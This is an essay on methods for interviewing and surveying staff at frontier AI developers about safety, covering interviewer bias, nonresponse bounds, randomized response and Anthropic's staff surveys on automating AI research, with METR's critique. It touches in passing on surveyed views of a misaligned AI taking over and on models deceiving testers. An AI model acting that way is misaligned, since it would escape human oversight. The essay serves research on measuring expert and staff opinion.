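Four employees of the invented company could all call a release safe and mean different things. A safety researcher may mean that the model didn't deceive its testers, a security engineer that nobody can steal it, a product engineer that it refuses dangerous requests, and a policy officer that it complies with the law. The interviewer can ask early on, "What would have to go wrong for you to call this release unsafe?" and use the participant's own words from then on. To compare participants' answers, she also needs to ask everyone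 about the same few named failures.

Respondents can interpret even plain terms differently. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work to its model Claude. Anthropic points out that some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

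### FAR.AI's interviews of 2023 and 2024

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The forecasts are now out of date, but the interviewer was unusually open about what went wrong.

The interviewer chose people for their seniority and diversity of opinion and background, but also for being easy to track down. Everyone approached already took seriously the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential AI safety organisation, took part; the interviewer approached some of its staff, but none were available.

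This was a serious gap because many participants criticised MIRI. Two said it had relied too much on idealised models of how agents behave, and another said it was too secretive. Evan Hubinger defended its theoretical work, saying that researchers at the time had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but his defence can't replace the institute's own account. If a company's product managers decline to be interviewed and its safety researchers then criticise them, the interviewer should take the specific criticisms back to the managers and, if they still decline, report their refusal.

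The questions also changed over the year as participants gave feedback. Improving questions is sensible in exploratory work, but it makes answers from the first and last interviews hard to count together. A researcher can keep three or four core questions fixed, let the rest change, and date each version.

The interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Some participants called this a bad definition and answered a different question that they preferred. The interviewer also charted participants' predictions of how many major breakthroughs human-level AI still needed, but asked only some of them and inferred the others' predictions from "the vibe of the conversation".

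In the report, "N respondents held view X" doesn't mean the other 17 − N rejected it, since not every topic came up in every interview. For instance, seven participants accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, two explicitly disagreed, and the other eight appear in neither count. The share who accepted the story could be anywhere from 41 percent, if all eight rejected it, to 88 percent, if all eight accepted it. Researchers should therefore report how many participants agreed, how many disagreed, and how many gave no clear answer or weren't asked.

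### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies on automating AI research, with eight and five participants. Their 25 participants were seven researchers at frontier developers, four who had left one, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. They name Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the employers but don't say how many participants came from each. This protects the participants, but readers can't tell whether most of the seven worked for the same company.

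Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more doubtful. Former company staff were split between the two views. Some company researchers said they differed from academics because they had watched progress up close and seen old objections fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and more sceptical participants noted that companies have investors to impress.

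Part of the gap may come from what people feel free to say. One academic said that colleagues who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that talking about them at a university could cost people funding, whereas his own leaders encouraged it. Participants at the companies also said that strong believers often leave universities to join the companies. If so, people's beliefs may have determined where they work, rather than the other way round. A researcher could interview people who have recently moved between universities and companies about what they believed before and after, though they may misremember their earlier views.

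AI research has changed since these interviews in 2025. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code merged into its codebase. Academics who doubted that AI could carry out research tasks might answer differently now. But most participants treated having ideas and carrying them out as separate abilities, so those who doubted that AI could come up with groundbreaking ideas might still doubt it.

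### Who is asking

Staff adjust their answers to the interviewer. A well-known advocate of slowing down AI will hear more worry from people who want to please her or get a message out, and less from people who expect her to use their words against the company.

Field and colleagues began each interview by saying that David Krueger was supervising the research. Krueger had been one of FAR.AI's 17 experts, and said then that outsiders struggle to believe that "the problem is as bad as it actually is". Participants who knew his views could guess which answers he would like. They evidently felt able to disagree, since 16 of the 25 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, but nobody can tell how many softened their answers.

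An interviewer who used to work with the staff understands their jargon and gets more of them to agree to talk. But they may leave out whatever they assume she knows, saying something like "you remember how launches go". She can ask them to explain it as they would to a new hire. They may also remember which side she took in an old argument.

An interviewer appointed by the company can reach almost everyone, but participants know that their employer will hear the answers. In August 2025 Anthropic interviewed 53 of the 132 employees it had surveyed about their use of Claude. The company had 3,000 employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, so it interviewed fewer than 2 percent of them. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for respondents' names, teams and start dates. Some interviewees told their employer unwelcome things, such as that AI might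 eventually make them irrelevant. A tester would probably need more courage to tell the same interviewer that her manager had approved a reckless launch.

Two interviewers with different reputations can check for this effect by randomly dividing each group of participants between them. Suppose each interviews 20 people, and 12 tell the advocate that testing was rushed but only six tell her colleague. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29, so a study of this size can detect only very large effects.

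An AI interviewer would remove the human interviewer's reputation as a factor but cause other problems. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes two studies in which people talked to a customised voice agent with no researcher present, and reports that some of the results were incomplete, unusable or inconsistent with the interview plan. Staff at a frontier developer may also refuse to confide in a model made by another developer or by their own employer.

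### Technical bluffing

An engineer who says, "We ran the full agentic suite with proper elicitation," may be describing careful work or repeating a sentence from a summary. "Agentic" tests have the model carry out tasks by itself, and "elicitation" means getting the model to perform at its best. An interviewer who nods to avoid looking ignorant won't find out whether the engineer is describing careful work or repeating the summary.

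An interviewer can ask how many attempts the model got at each task, which version the team tested, and what a failed run looked like. Someone who ran the test can usually answer at least one of these questions without revealing a secret. Someone who didn't will often say so when asked politely, and can still be a good source on what the summary of the results said. Asking for an explanation "for a reader who has never seen such a test" gives an honest expert a reason to drop the jargon.

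It also helps if the interviewer knows the subject. Gao and colleagues used an interviewer who had experience building AI software and analysing its failures, and they consider this background essential for asking good follow-up questions. An interviewer without it can bring a technical colleague or have one read the transcript before a second conversation. But an expert interviewer may share an engineer's assumptions and so fail to question them. For example, both may assume that an automated score measures danger.

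### From transcripts to findings

After coding the transcripts, a researcher can ask a second person to code them independently to see where the labels depend on who assigns them.

Suppose two people read 40 transcripts and decide whether each one reports that a manager shortened a test. Both say yes to eight, both say no to 26, and they disagree on six, so they agree 85 percent of the time. But the first said yes to 10 transcripts and the second to 12, so they would agree 60 percent of the time by chance (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70). Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The researcher should then reread the six disputed transcripts, which may show that "shortened" was a poor label for a test that simply started late.

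A study can report two coders even if only one of them coded most of the interviews. In the study by Gao and colleagues, two authors worked through two transcripts together until they agreed, and one of them then coded the rest, with regular discussions and a review by three authors. Field coded his interviews alone and used Claude to sort participants into the categories shown in the charts. According to his abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. In the results, only 20 participants have a clear position, of whom ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six gave a mixed answer. The two counts may rest on different definitions, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which a second human coder might have noticed.

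The consent script for those interviews also didn't mention that Claude would read the anonymised transcripts. An OpenAI employee might object to a competitor's model reading their transcript.

In a member check, the researcher shows participants her account of what they told her and asks for corrections. For example, she may have written that managers cut a test from three weeks to one. The tester replies that nobody cut it, and that the test lost its last two weeks because the launch was moved to an earlier date. This correction changes the account of who was responsible, and a second coder could not have supplied it.

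A participant may ask the researcher to remove a true statement because it is dangerous. The researcher should remove it if that was the agreement, but shouldn't replace it with a milder version that is false. She can report how many people withdrew statements. She should send each person only the passages based on their own interview, since a full draft could expose someone else.

Field and colleagues let participants change or withdraw answers for 48 hours, then anonymised the transcripts. They also offered participants a chance to review their quotes before publication. Anonymising quickly protects participants but makes it harder to ask them later what they meant. Some participants will approve a draft out of politeness or without remembering what they said. Even a careful check shows only that the researcher understood the participant, who may still be wrong about facts such as dates.

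### Watching people instead of interviewing them

The journalist Jasmine Sun observes the AI industry at its parties and conferences. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she also interviews researchers at frontier developers, off the record, for an hour at a time. She asks what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left.

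Her question works well because it is concrete and few people have a prepared answer to it. But she doesn't say how many people she asked, and some were friends or acquaintances, so readers can't convert "almost everyone" into a percentage.

Sun also heard views she might never have thought to ask about. At a conference workshop, someone told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about humans, whom he called "the monkeys", still being in charge. Another influential person told her on a walk that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. She doesn't think such views are common inside AI companies, but readers could easily conclude otherwise, because people remember and repeat striking remarks more than dull ones.

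She repeated these remarks without naming the speakers, whom she described as off-the-record or Chatham House contacts. The Chatham House Rule allows people to use what they heard but not to reveal who said it. "Off the record" has no fixed meaning. Some people take it to rule out any publication, while others mind only if their name appears. Interviewers should therefore avoid relying on the phrase. Before the conversation starts, they can ask separately whether they may quote the speaker, how they may describe the speaker, and whether they may use the information to question someone else.

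An observer can learn at parties what people in the industry admire or mock, but has to get inside a company to see how they test a model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, relies on 22 interviews partly because researchers have trouble getting into such workplaces to observe them. Interviews also let people explain why they did something, which an observer can only guess. However, participants may make their work sound more careful than it is.

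The closest thing to workplace observation at frontier developers is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI that examined how the companies use AI in their own work. The pilots suggested that such reviews are feasible, but they didn't cover every part of that work that matters for safety. Staff may also behave more carefully when an assessor is present. An assessor who attends enough launch meetings may still see a tester begin to object and a manager move on to the next item, but she would have to ask the tester afterwards what he had been about to say.

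## Surveying staff on sensitive questions

An assessor can ask one tester about an objection he didn't raise at a launch meeting. A researcher needs a survey to find out how many others at the company also kept objections to themselves. Everyone answers the same questions, in ten minutes instead of an hour, and without having to watch an interviewer's reaction. But the researcher can't ask people what they meant. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, and they acknowledge that they don't know why anyone agreed or disagreed. This is another reason to interview some staff before surveying the rest.

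### Items that people in different jobs read alike

Because "safety" means different things in different jobs, "Did the safety tests have enough time?" is a poor item. A better one defines the tests, names the release and lets people say that they don't know:

> "Cyberattack tests" means attempts, before the March release, to get the model to help someone break into computer systems. Did these tests have enough time?
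> *Yes / No / I saw too little to judge / I would rather not answer*

Questions that aren't about a named release need a specific time period, such as "in the past six months", because "recently" may mean last week to one person and last year to another.

The third answer can change the result substantially. Suppose 200 people respond, of whom 44 say no, 56 say yes and 100 say they saw too little. The 44 who think the tests were too short are 22 percent of all respondents but 44 percent of those who felt able to judge, and the researcher should report both figures. Without the third answer, many of the 100 would guess or repeat what the company had announced. The fourth answer needs its own box because people may choose it out of fear rather than ignorance.

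Many "don't know" answers can also be a sign of a badly written question. When Schuett and colleagues asked whether AI companies should adopt enterprise risk management (managing all of an organisation's risks together), about a quarter of the experts answered "I don't know". The researchers suspect that many didn't know the term, and say they should have explained it more accessibly.

On average, 85 percent of those experts agreed with each of the 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues think the abstract wording contributed to this. People can more easily agree that companies should assess risks before a release than that they should delay one by three weeks. Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. To check for this, a researcher can show a random half of the staff "The tests had enough time" and the other half "The tests did not have enough time". If 70 percent agree with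 the first statement and 50 percent with the second, at least about 20 percent would have agreed with both.

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys published AI researchers, tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, according to its *FAQ*. For a staff survey, the researcher could do this with one former employee from each function, leaving all current staff available for the survey itself.

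### Asking for a probability in more than one way

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave an even chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey they were more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Anyone who had used only one wording would have reported its date as what researchers believe.

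The AI Impacts survey was more consistent on the chance of disaster. It asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random, one with a 100-year limit. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the other. Random assignment lets researchers check whether the answers make sense together, since an event can't be more likely within 100 years than over all time.

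Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. It also notes that the versions it used got similar answers, but this defence is weaker because they all mention extinction.

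An open question avoids the problem, but it measures what concerns people most rather than how likely they think a risk is. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what concerned them, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes this to suggest that researchers aren't worried about existential risk. But a researcher who sees misinformation every day could name that as her main concern and still think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction. Likewise, a tester who names the launch deadline as her biggest worry may also think the model is dangerous.

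A staff survey could ask a random half for the probability that someone will publish a way around a new safeguard within six months, and the other half for the date by which there is a 50 percent chance that this will have happened. If the first half typically answers 20 percent and the second half typically gives a date three months away, which implies at least a 50 percent chance within six months, staff don't have a stable forecast for the researcher to report.

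### What the people who don't answer could be hiding

Suppose only a tenth of the staff respond to a survey, and 40 percent of them say a release was under-tested. The economist Charles Manski showed how to work out what we can conclude from such a result without assuming anything about the people who didn't respond.

Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold the view, and *q* the unknown share of nonrespondents who do. The share of all staff who hold the view is then *rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*. This lies between *rs*, if no nonrespondents hold the view (*q* = 0), and *rs* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do (*q* = 1).

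| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 94% |
| 30% | 12% | 82% |
| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 70% | 28% | 58% |
| 90% | 36% | 46% |

The distance between the two limits is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, whatever the size of the company. At a response rate of 10 percent, the limits are 90 points apart whether 20 people responded or 2,000. With 2,000 respondents, the usual margin of error can be two points, because it covers only chance variation in who was sampled. The limits assume that respondents told the truth.

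Researchers usually narrow the range by weighting the groups, which works only if respondents in each group hold the view as often as non-respondents. Suppose critics in every group at the invented company are twice as likely to respond as their satisfied colleagues. The weighted figure would then be about 35 percent instead of the true 22 percent, because the weights correct for the overrepresentation of safety staff but not of critics within each group.

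People who choose to attend an event can differ greatly from the group they seem to represent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard a close adaptation of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The wording, the date and the kind of people differed too, so self-selection explains only part of the gap. Still, a researcher who hands out a survey after a lunchtime talk on AI risk should expect a similar skew.

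A researcher can also report how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a finding. If 10 percent of staff respond and 40 percent of those respondents are critical, critics would be a majority of all staff only if at least 51 percent of nonrespondents were critical too. Readers can then judge whether an 11-point difference between the two groups is plausible.

Following up with a few of the staff who didn't answer narrows the range of possible results much more than sending the survey to more people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 staff answer, 40 of them critically. The critical share of the whole staff could then be anywhere from 4 to 94 percent. The researcher picks 60 of the other 900 at random and contacts each one personally. If 45 of them answer and nine are critical, then between 15 and 40 percent of the 60 are critical. Apart from sampling error, this narrows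 the range for the whole staff to between about 18 and 40 percent. Repeated messages can frighten people who have reason to fear their employer, so the researcher should stop when someone declines.

### AI Impacts' survey of December 2024

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or similar harm was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome.

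With a tenth responding, the share of all those researchers who would give at least a 10 percent chance could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. The median could be any value, because most of the researchers didn't respond.

Such extremes are unlikely, and AI Impacts has some evidence against them, mostly from the 2023 survey, when 15 percent responded. AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually, paid respondents, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about extinction had no special reason to take part. It then compared response rates and answers across groups. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction.

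In the most persuasive check, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5 percent, the same as all respondents. Worried enthusiasts therefore didn't produce the 2023 result. But the check can't show what unconcerned researchers who ignored the invitation would have said.

AI Impacts also accounted for people who quit partway through. Even if the least concerned 5 percent had left before the last extinction question and another 5 percent had skipped it, the median answer would still have been 5 percent. This is Manski's reasoning, and it works well here because so few people left.

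A small nonresponse bias could pull the median risk estimate below the reported 10 percent. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of nonrespondents might avoid the survey for reasons connected with their opinions, though it doubts the figure is so high. If that figure were right for the 2024 survey, those nonrespondents all thought the risk negligible, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least a 10 percent chance would fall from 51 to about 46 percent. The median would then be below 10 percent, but a large minority of researchers would still give at least a 10 percent chance.

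The same caution applies to the rise in the median from 5 percent in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion, or in who replied, could move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

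None of these figures describes the staff of frontier developers. The survey covers people who publish, so it leaves out security engineers and policy staff who never write papers. AI Impacts thinks it probably also underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Published academics can't stand in for these researchers, since Field and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about explosive progress. Other expert surveys have the same gap. Only nine of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they worked at a frontier AI company.

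### Company employees in an expert survey

In their 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts and 51 responded, including 25 from AI companies in a group that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. They collected names in a separate survey from the answers, and 33 people agreed to be publicly named as participants.

Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, and 50 of them agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model. These 50 are 54 percent of everyone invited, so a majority agreed even if the 41 who did not respond all disagreed.

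The list doesn't represent the companies. Schuett and colleagues chose organisations first and then people within them, mostly for their work on AI safety and governance, and they say the list was probably biased towards experts they knew. A product engineer with no record in safety was unlikely to be invited. An employee's name on the published list also doesn't show whether her employer or colleagues agree with her.

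Company employees agreed with the statements more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Schuett and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test overstates the evidence because it treats one person's ratings of as many as 50 statements as if they came from different people. They report a test statistic of 325,295. If each person counted once, it couldn't exceed 325, the number of ways to pair one of the 25 people in one group with one of the 13 in the other.

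Employees agreed less strongly than other respondents with some statements. They averaged 0.5 on whether companies should notify a government body before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.5 for academics. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with groups this small it could easily be chance. Even so, people who support safety in general may not support a measure that would constrain their own employer.

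### Hiding each person's answer

Even in an anonymous survey, an employee may suspect that the company could trace her answer. In *Randomized Response* (1965), the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to make any single answer ambiguous.

The researcher writes a sensitive statement and its opposite, such as "I think the last release was under-tested" and "I don't think the last release was under-tested." Each person secretly picks one at random to answer, with a probability of 0.75 for the sensitive statement. For example, they could answer the sensitive statement if a friend whom the employer couldn't identify was born between January and September, as about three quarters of people are. The researcher sees only "yes" or "no" and doesn't know which statement the person was answering.

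She can still estimate π, the share who hold the view. The expected share of "yes" answers is λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π), so π = (λ − 0.25) ÷ 0.5. If 40 percent say yes, she estimates that (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 30 percent, hold the view.

Warner's method is less precise than a direct question. With 200 respondents, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.5, or 6.9 percentage points. A direct question would have a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200), or 3.2 points. Warner's method would need about 914 respondents to match that.

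The method is worth using only if a direct question would produce many false answers. In this example, the two are about equally accurate when a direct question underestimates the share of critics by six points, which would happen if a fifth of them hid their view. If fewer would hide it, asking directly is better.

The protection is also partial. In the example, someone who says yes has a 56 percent chance of holding the view, compared with 12.5 percent for someone who says no, so a manager with access to the individual answers would learn something. If staff answered the question three times, with fresh randomisation each time, someone who said yes every time would have a 92 percent chance of holding the view.

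Some people will refuse to say yes even when the device calls for it. If a tenth of the staff always say no, the share of "yes" answers falls from 40 to 36 percent, and the estimate falls from 30 to 22 percent. Engineers can follow the arithmetic better than most respondents, which may help, but they may wonder whether the web page is recording which statement they chose.

Warner's method is too imprecise for a small team. If all 20 members of a team answer a direct question honestly, there is no sampling error. With Warner's method, the random choices alone would still produce a standard error of about 19 percentage points. If only four of the 20 said yes, the estimate would be minus 10 percent.

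A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a total. A random half of the staff sees four harmless statements, such as "I have changed teams", and reports how many are true. The other half does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first half averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 percent of staff hold the sensitive view.

A list experiment is even less precise. If each harmless statement is true of half the staff, independently of the others, one with 100 people in each half of the sample has a standard error of about 15 points. Matching the precision of the direct question would take about 4,200 people, more than twice the staff of the invented company. Choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person reduces the error, because most people will then give totals near the middle.

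The method also gives no protection to someone for whom all five statements are true, since a total of five reveals that the sensitive one is true. At a small company, other totals can reveal this too. A manager who knows that exactly two of the harmless statements are true of an engineer can infer from a total of three that the sensitive one is also true. The harmless statements should therefore be about things that colleagues can't see.

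### Asking people to predict their colleagues' answers

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes a survey method that rewards honest answers instead of concealing what each person answered. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30 percent of staff say the release was under-tested, but the typical prediction was that 15 percent would. Each person who said it was under-tested scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.69. Those who said the testing was adequate score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or about −0.19, because their answer was less common than predicted. People earn a second score for predicting accurately.

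Prelec assumed that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A worried engineer will then expect worry to be more common than her colleagues think, and so expect an honest answer to score well. He proved that under certain assumptions, including that the group is large and its members start with the same beliefs about the group, each person's best strategy is to answer truthfully as long as everyone else does.

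A team of ten people meets none of these conditions well. One person's answer changes the result by 10 percentage points. Colleagues who eat lunch together already know who is worried, so they don't need to infer it from their own opinion. They could also agree on their answers in advance. Most importantly, a $50 bonus is no help to someone who fears losing her job and her shares, and paying it according to her score may require linking her name to her answers.

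The predictions can be useful without the rewards. If 22 percent of staff think a release was under-tested and they predict on average that 8 percent do, many critics probably don't realise how many colleagues agree with them. But the comparison depends on critics answering honestly. If most of them hide their view, the survey may also find 8 percent, and the prediction will look accurate.

Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. Its report first presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute later restored the question's wording. An expert who is sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel will choose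 "rapid" sees no chance of a majority choosing it. Asking staff "How many of your colleagues think this model is dangerous?" likewise doesn't measure how dangerous staff think it is.

### The poll that found 82 percent had stayed silent

In the October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern because raising it felt risky. The question combines several things that a researcher would want to measure separately.

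The question covers accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets train times wrong counts the same as a tester who didn't mention that a model can help with cyberattacks. It also includes a motive, so someone who stayed quiet because the meeting had run out of time has no good answer. The result doesn't show how many people had a concern, or how many raised it the next day.

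As Mousicos reports it, the question also has no time limit. If 30 percent of people stayed quiet at least once in any given year, independently of other years, 83 percent would have done so within five years. The headline figure could therefore come from a workforce that usually speaks up.

It is also unclear whether the 54 percent who said it had happened more than once are a share of everyone in the poll or only of those who had ever stayed silent. On the first reading, 28 percent of everyone polled stayed silent exactly once; on the second, only 44 percent of everyone polled did so repeatedly.

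Who was eligible for the survey matters at least as much as how the questions were worded. Mousicos calls the respondents "AI workers" and people "working directly on the technology". Both descriptions could fit a researcher at Anthropic or someone who adds a purchased chatbot to a bank's website, and there are far more people in the second group.

A pollster's recruiting method can fill a sample with ineligible people. Suppose an agency uses a commercial panel, where people take surveys for money. If one panel member in 50 works in AI, and one in 20 of the rest pretends to in order to qualify, about 71 percent of the "AI workers" in the sample will be impostors. An invitation that mentions silence about safety would attract real AI workers, but too many of them would be people with a story to tell about it. Anyone who wants to quote the 82 percent should first find out where the agency recruited,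 what job people needed to qualify, how it checked that they had that job, and how many people ignored the invitation.

Another result gives a reason to doubt that the respondents resemble AI researchers: 72 percent said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities. In the same month, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers, and just under 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, 34 percent preferred a slower pace, but that survey was from December 2024, before the incidents of 2026. A pause is more drastic than a slowdown, so it should attract less support, unless the question was worded to make it more appealing, for example by promising that every company would take part.

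A better survey would split the 82 percent question into parts and ask them in order:

1. "In the past six months, did you think that a model your team worked on could cause serious harm?"
2. "If so, did you tell anyone at the company who could act on it?"
3. "If you told nobody, what was the main reason?"

The third question should offer answers such as "someone else had already raised it" as well as fear of dismissal. Suppose 200 staff at one developer respond and 60 had such a concern. Of those 60, 45 told someone and nine of the other 15 stayed silent out of fear. The researcher could then report that 15 percent of the respondents who had a concern, and 4.5 percent of all respondents, stayed silent out of fear.

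## Using answers that the developer itself collects or supplies

A developer that surveys its own staff knows who works there and can ask about confidential tests. But it has a stake in the answers, because it may use them to decide which precautions a new model needs.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has used staff answers in this way for several models. Until early 2026, its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to argue in writing that it had made the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals acceptably low.

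Anthropic relied on automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold, until its models began to pass them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run up to 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Anthropic therefore based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) had already included a section on such a survey.

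| Model | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of the coding tool Claude Code | Could the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | None thought it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 technical staff, including some in infrastructure and maintenance | Is it more than 50 percent likely that three months of better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | 11 said it was unlikely, three likely, and two that it was already possible; after follow-up, Anthropic reported that none thought so |
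| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 18 participants | Is the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, or could it be within three months? | One said it already was, and four gave it a 50 percent chance within three months; Anthropic didn't follow up |

One strength of the Opus 4.5 survey was that participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and took notes, so their answers drew on recent, first-hand experience. Anthropic also set a pass mark, under which it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. This was lenient, because Anthropic could still have ruled out the threshold if eight of the 18 participants had said yes.

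Anthropic set no numerical cutoff for Opus 4.6. It expected a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company, so it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many.

Anthropic also changed whom it asked. It worried that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, although people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Both concerns are reasonable, but the change makes the surveys hard to compare. The average estimated productivity gain fell from 220 percent for Opus 4.5 to 152 percent for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic links the lower figures to the different sample.

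The first answers about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were almost the same. Five of 16 people (31 percent) thought Opus 4.6 was or could soon be a replacement, and five of 18 (28 percent) thought so of Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview did much better on most of Anthropic's research tests. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a large change in what staff thought.

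By then the question no longer matched the threshold either. Under Anthropic's revised policy, the threshold is whether a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic says it decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because of its experience using the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The company admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to others. Outsiders can't inspect the officer's impression of those conversations, whereas they can at least count the 18 answers.

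Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no separate section on a staff survey. Its section on AI research instead includes examples of the model's mistakes, measures of how fast research is moving, and outside testing.

### METR's objections

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR (2026) published an outside review of the report's argument on 8 May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but readers of the system card had neither.

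METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects most strongly to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have reported the same zero whether all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. METR suggests adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

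The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants that it was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers this framing a minor problem, but participants could easily tell which answer their employer expected.

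Even a perfect answer to this question would leave a gap in Anthropic's argument, because research could speed up enormously without a model completely replacing any one researcher. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

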